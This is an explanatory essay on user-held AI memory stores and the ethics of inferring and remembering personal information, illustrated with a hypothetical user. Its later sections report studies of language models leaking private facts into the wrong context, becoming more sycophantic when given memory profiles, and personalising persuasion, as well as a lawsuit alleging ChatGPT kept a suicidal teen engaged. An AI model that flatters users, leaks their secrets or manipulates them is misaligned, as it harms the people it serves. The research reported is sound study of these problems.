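A profile on one laptop is of little use to a service that needs it while the laptop is closed. A personal store solves this by staying online. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, started the Solid project to build such stores, called pods. A person chooses where to keep her pod, and applications need her permission to read or change particular data in it, which she can later withdraw. If she changes applications, the data stays in the pod.

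Solid is not widely used. Stanford HAI attributes this to the difficulty of running one's own storage, a shortage of mature software for Solid, and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language.

Shah, South and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, proposed the Human Context Protocol (HCP) as a successor suited to language models. People would write down their preferences in their own words, and assistants would read them instead of guessing from behaviour. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, so HCP doesn't dictate what the store looks like inside. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* lists three tools that an assistant could call:

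- one that defines how the preferences are organised
- one that searches them
- one that updates them.

Shah and colleagues built a working prototype. The lab says it still aims to create a reference implementation, the version that other developers would copy.

In March 2026 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business held a two-day Global Memory Workshop on the same idea. The aim was a "portable, persistent personal memory" that the individual governs and every assistant can use. The participants wanted open standards first, then trials in education, health and employment services, and federal privacy law to support them. In one of their examples, Alice switches maths programs and lets the new one read her test results and learning preferences so she doesn't have to start again.

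### One request from a travel assistant

Suppose Nadia is going to Lisbon for the weekend and asks a travel assistant to book a restaurant. Her store contains four entries, each labelled with its origin.

| Entry | Category | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "No dietary restrictions" | Diet | Nadia wrote it |
| "Has coeliac disease" | Health | An assistant inferred it, and Nadia hasn't confirmed it |
| "Wants a new job by the summer" | Work | Nadia wrote it |
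| "Doesn't want to leave colleagues short-staffed" | Work | Nadia wrote it |

Under the workshop's design, the request would go like this:

1. The travel assistant asks for Nadia's dietary needs. With the question it sends a token, a digital pass that shows which permissions she has granted.
2. The store checks the token. Nadia has let this assistant read the category "diet" until Sunday, so the request can proceed.
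3. Software called a context router searches the permitted entries and selects the least that will do the job.
4. The store returns one line: "No dietary restrictions".
5. The store records the access in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Nadia can look up which assistant read the entry and when.

If the assistant asked about her job, the store would block the request. But the design depends on accurate labels. If an assistant had filed the coeliac note under "diet", the router might have returned both lines, and the travel assistant would probably have booked somewhere gluten-free to be safe. Stanford HAI therefore wants stores to strictly separate what people declare from what models infer, and to leave every inference open to correction.

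A shared store also makes an error more harmful, because every connected service may read it. The workshop's report includes a sample vaccination record, for a boy called Ethan, that was last updated in February 2026 but lists a flu vaccination in October 2026. A person would spot the typing error, but a clinic's software might import it. On the other hand, Nadia could correct a mistake once, and every service that retrieved the data again would get the corrected version.

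The travel industry already has a format for such profiles. *What preference fields are in the profile?*, from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), describes HATPro, a free standard for travellers' diets, access needs and room preferences. Travellers can fill it in gradually, for instance by answering a few questions about golf when they plan a golfing holiday. A food tour operator could then read guests' allergies from their profiles instead of sending out forms. DIF argues that even advanced AI can't guess such needs unless people share them. Nadia's problem is that assistants guess anyway, and a line in her own words would at least give them better information.

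### What another service can use

Almost any language model can read "No dietary restrictions". Most other forms of user model work only with the system that produced them.

| Form | Can another service use it? |
|---|---|
| Plain-text notes | Yes |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) | Only with the same embedding model, but a new service can make its own from the text |
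| A learned user vector | Only with the same shared dimensions |
| An adapter | Only with the network it was trained for |
| Activations | No, in practice |

In the earlier example, Nadia's vector was 2 for brevity and 1 for formality. Another company's first dimension might be humour, so the same two numbers would give humour twice the weight of that company's second dimension. Activations don't transfer reliably either, even when researchers convert them to fit another model, as Holmov and colleagues did.

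Another advantage of text is that Nadia can edit it. None of the systems in the earlier examples worked out that she is loyal to her colleagues, because she never mentioned it. In a text profile she can write that down, along with why she would rather leave in June than in April. She can also give her job search an end date.

Rich's old objections to asking people about themselves still apply, since a useful profile takes effort to write and people don't always describe themselves well. Stanford HAI accepts that systems relying on constant, deliberate input won't scale. It proposes letting assistants collect possible entries during ordinary conversation, with permission, and having the user inspect them. This makes the profile easier to fill but requires some of the checking that users of ChatGPT's memory already neglect.

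A correct entry doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time. The instruction was among the saved memories, but ChatGPT still didn't follow it reliably. This is one person's experience with an older system, but a portable profile would face the same risk with each new assistant that read it.

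### After the store has answered

Nadia can withdraw the travel assistant's permission on Sunday night. The assistant can then no longer query her profile, but it may have saved the answers it already received. DIF says that hotels can use HATPro without storing guests' data over time, but they may still store it.

The designers' main reply is to disclose as little as possible, since a service can't keep data it never received. Stanford HAI says a store should rely on rules it can enforce and audit rather than on the goodwill of the services that use it. This works only until the store shares Nadia's data. After that, she depends on the recipient's promises and the law, which is why the workshop also called for limits on secondary use and clear rules about who is liable.

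Short answers can still reveal a lot. A travel company can infer someone's probable religion from "keeps kosher". A company could also build its own profile by asking about diet in May, budget in June and travelling companions in July. Nadia could notice this if she read the log.

### Theft and court orders

A single store of information about someone's health, work and family life would be worth stealing. *LLMs remember your code, not your life*, an article in The Next Web, describes how its contributor keeps personal notes in a private folder on GitHub and makes them available to several assistants through one password-protected connection. This setup is convenient and is the best example here of a personal store in daily use. But anyone who obtained the credentials might be able to read everything the assistants can. The notes also sit on servers owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company,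 so even this store depends on a large firm.

Shah and colleagues propose strong authentication, and the workshop's design gives each service access to only some categories. Keeping the most sensitive entries on a device would reduce the risk further. A thief who broke into an AI company today could take millions of profiles, while one who broke into Nadia's personal store would get only hers. But Nadia has no security team, as companies do. Nobody has run personal AI stores at a large enough scale to show which arrangement loses more data.

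Keeping the profile herself wouldn't protect Nadia from a court either. If she sued her employer, its lawyers could ask her for the store instead of OpenAI. The workshop's participants suggested giving conversations with AI something close to attorney–client privilege. The judge in the *Heppner* case refused to do this under existing law.

### Who sets all the permissions?

If Nadia used ten services and sorted her profile into eight categories, she would have to make 80 yes-or-no decisions about permissions, and then decide how long each permission should last. The developer writing for O'Reilly spent a year trying three places to keep a personal profile and concluded that deciding who could read, add to, change or remove each piece of it was harder than storing it.

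Advocates of user-held profiles hope that language models will take over most of this work. Joshi, a fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, wants people to be able to tell an assistant to use health conversations only when they ask for health advice, and never for work. That instruction could replace a page of switches, but a model would have to interpret it, and "work" might include an email asking for time off to see a doctor. Stanford HAI suggests showing people a preview before sharing, which would catch some misreadings but interrupt them more often. Its report leaves open whether permissions should attach to a subject, a purpose, a role or a single session.

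### Why companies might not cooperate

The longer Nadia uses one assistant, the more she loses by leaving it. AI Frontiers' *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* calls this a "context flywheel", in which users find it hard to leave a service that has a lot of information about them, and the service collects more as they stay. Stanford HAI similarly argues that the companies best placed to build rich profiles gain most from keeping those profiles in one place.

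In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues reply that a shared preference layer would make switching between AI services easier and so increase competition. Users and smaller companies therefore have good reason to want HCP, but a market leader has a reason to avoid it. The existing import tools fit this pattern. Anthropic and Google built tools for people moving from ChatGPT, while OpenAI, which has the most users to lose, documents no equivalent.

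Technical standards alone can't make companies share users' data. Many assistants already support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI to outside data and tools, and The Next Web's contributor used it for the notes on GitHub. But AI Frontiers points out that MCP can reach only what a company chooses to expose, and proposes guaranteeing authorised developers access to users' data on the major platforms. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) likewise want open protocols backed by open access to the underlying services. Europe's right to data portability doesn't go that far, since it excludes what a company has inferred about a user.

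In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the software company Notion published a joint letter, Interoperable Context (2026). They committed to shared standards that would let people move instructions, documents and "skills" (reusable directions for a task) between AI tools. They also wrote that users and platforms may reasonably expect memories, personalisation and conversation histories to stay private within a platform. Nadia could therefore take her CV and her instructions for editing it to any company that adopted the standards, but the commitment wouldn't require any company to share its record that she "is job hunting".

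## How much should a system be allowed to infer and remember?

Even if Nadia maintained her own profile, someone would still have to decide what an assistant may infer about her. Neither the false claim that she has coeliac disease nor the true claim that she is job hunting is a matter of life and death. But suppose Nadia starts writing to her assistant at four in the morning. She stops asking about jobs, says she can't see the point of cooking, and asks whether it is normal to feel nothing about things she used to enjoy. She never mentions depression, but a system could infer that she is having a depressive episode.

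### The case for inferring freely

In May 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, defended broad inference in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. It starts from the economist Herbert Simon's point that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. ITIF argues that people have more options than they can examine, so their freedom depends partly on help sorting them, an idea it calls "practical autonomy". For example, an assistant that knows Nadia wants a new job by the summer can select three suitable vacancies from three thousand to show her.

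In the 1990s people arranged their own news and weather on personal homepages such as My Yahoo. As the web grew, this took too much work, and companies turned to systems that learned from what people did. Inference can also help people who can't easily say what they need. Someone who struggles with long paragraphs may not know that shorter ones would help, or may be tired of explaining. A depressed person may find it especially hard to ask.

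ITIF accepts that people should be able to see, delete and move what a system remembers, but it wants regulators to act on demonstrated harm rather than restrict inference in advance. It recalls that campaigners in the 2000s called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips", but that businesses mostly ended up using the tags for things like stock control, road tolls and hotel keys.

ITIF also treats people's continued use of personalised services as evidence that they accept the trade. That evidence is weak when memory is on by default, and Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the party host shows how easily an observer can misread behaviour. ITIF adds that people can always override a recommendation. Nadia can ignore a gluten-free recipe, but she can't override the system's reason for suggesting it if she doesn't know what that reason is. ITIF's demand for evidence of harm is fair, and researchers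 have recently produced a good deal of it.

### Facts in the wrong setting

In her influential paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not her employer. Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by whom it concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it was shared.

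On this view an assistant may remember a great deal about Nadia, provided it uses each fact only where it belongs. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 recorded facts each, then gave a model all of one person's facts and asked it to write a message, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. GPT-5 had labelled which facts each message needed and which it should leave out, from three points of view ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned. The researchers counted only the facts that were labelled the same way from all three.

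Each model wrote every message five times. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The models often picked the right subject for a message but included too much detail about it. One message told a landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the leaks, but GPT-5 then left out more of the necessary information.

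Leaks also add up. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If a fact has probability p of slipping into any one message, the probability that it slips out at least once in n messages is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 5% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one of 40 messages reveals it is 87%. Scoring a model on whether it ever leaks information is harsh, but it suits secrets because a single leak is enough for Nadia's employer to learn about her job search.

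One weakness of the test is that GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested. Another, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), is that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce. But other studies have found similar problems in AI systems. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates of 16% to 51% among AI agents doing simulated office work. *FORGETMENOT* reports that in a proof of concept with a real product, Gemini disclosed stored facts to an email's recipient at a rate of 31.9%.

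*PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, reports that systems have the most trouble withholding private facts that look relevant to the task. For example, if Nadia asked an assistant to write to her manager about summer holiday cover, her plan to leave her job by then would look very relevant.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when one assistant serves every setting. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) points out that people are known in different ways in different relationships, and that a general-purpose assistant blurs those boundaries. OpenAI and Anthropic restore some of them by offering separate memory for separate projects. Contextual integrity is also harder to apply to inferences. Nadia never said in any setting that she was job hunting; the system inferred it from a legal question and a CV. One sensible extension of Nissenbaum's rule would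 let the system use an inference only for purposes that suit every piece of information behind it.

### Assistants that agree too readily

Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe a model flattering or agreeing with someone who needs correcting. Memory can make this worse by supplying beliefs to agree with. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) notes that a memory system can bring back a belief without the user repeating it. If Nadia wrote in a bad week that she was useless at her job, that remark could affect the career advice she got months later.

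Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to study how interaction context affects sycophancy. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, all adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person asking was in the wrong.

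Without any profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. Profiles raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. Giving Gemini the full conversations raised its rate by only 12 points, although they contained everything in the profiles. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with each profile may have had more influence than the information in it.

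In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a profile has to match the user to increase inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Placing a short profile of the right user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, while a profile of somebody else changed little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

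Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *PersistBench*. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% on tests for sycophancy and 53% on tests for bringing in irrelevant memories. These figures don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a failure if one of three replies was bad.

They also tested a remedy that let the model see only memories whose wording was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, the use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

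Memory therefore makes many models agree with users when they shouldn't. But the effect varies so much between models that developers can probably reduce it a good deal without removing memory. This favours ITIF's approach of fixing the harm while keeping the feature.

### Does a profile make people easier to persuade?

A system that knows Nadia well might also use that knowledge to change her mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, online for ten minutes. Their opponent was either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

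GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them, which is the comparison that matters for user models. An *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew this second finding because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so personal information might have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

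Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways, one of which was to tell the model what the person thought and why. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. A model simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, although more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

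More recent experiments also cast doubt on the idea that personal details make persuasion much more effective. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people about a flood barrier for an invented city. An assistant then argued against the experts' advice, sometimes with explanations tailored to the person's work or hobbies. The untailored assistant persuaded people most. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations. Personalised messages beat generic ones in one study but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A shop that relied on the false coeliac note might therefore sell Nadia less than a shop that knew nothing about her.

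Laboratory results may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot that quietly promoted a universal basic income to some of them. Eight weeks of quiet promotion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The study didn't test profiles, but it suggests that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own.

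None of these experiments gave a model years of someone's private chats, and most concerned politics or charity. Ireri expects richer information to make models more persuasive, which is plausible but untested. On the evidence so far, Nadia has more reason to worry that a profile will make her assistant agree with her than that it will help the assistant change her mind.

A team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. To personalise the comments, the team first used another model to infer each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers decided not to publish the experiment. According to Ireri, the personalised comments were up to six times as persuasive as human ones in the preliminary results.

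The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules on AI-written comments. Users and moderators replied that nobody had consented to the profiling or the attempts at persuasion. Contextual integrity explains why the users could object even though every post was public. They had written for other people in a discussion, and the researchers used their posts to profile them.

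### Justifying a conclusion first

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argued that European law gives people too little power over what organisations conclude about them. Their proposed right covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to show that:

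1. the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion
2. the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge the conclusion afterwards.

Suppose a company wanted to sell Nadia's employer an estimate that she is 65% likely to be job hunting. The company would have to justify using private questions about notice periods to decide promotions, and it would probably fail at the first step. Putting the burden of justification on the company helps people who don't know that a score exists.

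ITIF objects to advance restrictions in general because large companies can absorb the legal costs more easily than small ones, and because the restrictions delay useful features. The right is also workable only for conclusions that a company saves or acts on, since a language model may make several assumptions about its user in every reply and no company could justify each of them. It would not cover a dinner suggestion, and might not cover the coeliac note unless someone such as an insurer used it.

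### Asking instead of guessing

A simpler view is that assistants should ask. Asking "Is the cake for you?" would have prevented the coeliac note. Some users want to go further, and one participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* said that memory "should be user-edited, no need for the LLM to refine".

Rich's objections to relying on questions apply here too. Questions can also reveal the system's inferences to other people. If Nadia were sharing her screen at work when the assistant asked whether she was still planning to leave, her colleagues would see the question.

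A system has to tentatively infer something before it can ask about it. The assistant would ask Nadia how she had been sleeping only if it had already inferred a possible problem from her messages at four in the morning. A requirement to ask therefore works better as a limit on what a system may save or act on than as a ban on inference.

### Three conclusions about Nadia

| Position | "Has coeliac disease" (false) | "Is job hunting" (true) | "May be depressed" (uncertain) |
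|---|---|---|---|
| Infer freely | Save it and let Nadia correct it | Save it and suggest vacancies | Infer it and offer support |
| Contextual integrity | Use it only for food and health | Use it for career help and keep it from her employer | Respond in the conversation and keep it out of unrelated tasks |
| Reasonable inferences | Prove that cake requests are good evidence before any important use | Justify it before it affects her career | Test the method first and let her challenge the result |
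| Ask first | "Is the cake for you?" | "Shall I remember that you're looking for work?" | "How have you been sleeping?" |

Asking Nadia is the best way to handle the coeliac note, because she only has to give one short answer. If the system infers freely, she has to notice a mistake that she may never see. Contextual integrity doesn't help much either, since information can be shared appropriately and still be false.

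None of the four positions would easily justify telling Nadia's employer about her job search. They differ on showing her an advertisement for a recruitment agency. ITIF would look for evidence that the advertisement harmed her. Under contextual integrity, the advertisement is suspect even if she likes it, because she asked about notice periods to get an answer and the advertisement uses her question for another purpose.

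Failing to infer could do the most damage in the case of the depressive episode. But a system that looks for depression will often be wrong when it flags someone. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 users are depressed, and that the software recognises 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) It would flag 40 people who are depressed and 95 who aren't, so only about 30% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

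Whether 30% is enough depends on what the system does next. If p is the probability that the conclusion is right, acting on it is worthwhile when:

p × benefit if right > (1 − p) × harm if wrong

A gentle question does little harm if Nadia is fine, so a 30% chance that she is depressed is more than enough reason to ask. The same 30% would not justify keeping a lasting note that she is depressed, and it would justify messaging her partner even less.

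If Nadia wrote that she no longer wanted to live, all four positions could support an immediate response. Contextual integrity allows it, because even a stranger on a train may step in when someone is in danger. Developers can test a method for detecting crises before they release it, as Wachter and Mittelstadt would want. An assistant that asks before it assumes can ask her directly whether she is safe.

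The harder disagreement is about memory, since recognising a crisis may depend on earlier messages. If the system always had to ask first, it would need Nadia's permission to use them when she was least able to think about it. None of the experiments described above measured how much harm a missed crisis does, so nobody can weigh that harm precisely against the downsides of watching everyone.

Memory may also make a crisis worse. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, are suing OpenAI. Ireri reports that their complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory stored intimate details about him and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged, and that ChatGPT continued the conversations despite clear signs of danger. If both allegations are true, the system used detailed information about him for the wrong purpose, though Ireri cautions that it is difficult to prove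 that memory caused harm.

One compromise would let a safety system read recent messages for signs of danger, but would bar every other use of what it finds and require the result to be deleted within weeks. The four positions would still differ over whether to keep any record once Nadia had recovered. ITIF's argument supports keeping one if it could help the assistant notice a relapse, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would want proof that it helped. Those who prefer asking would leave the choice to Nadia, who by then would be well enough to make it.
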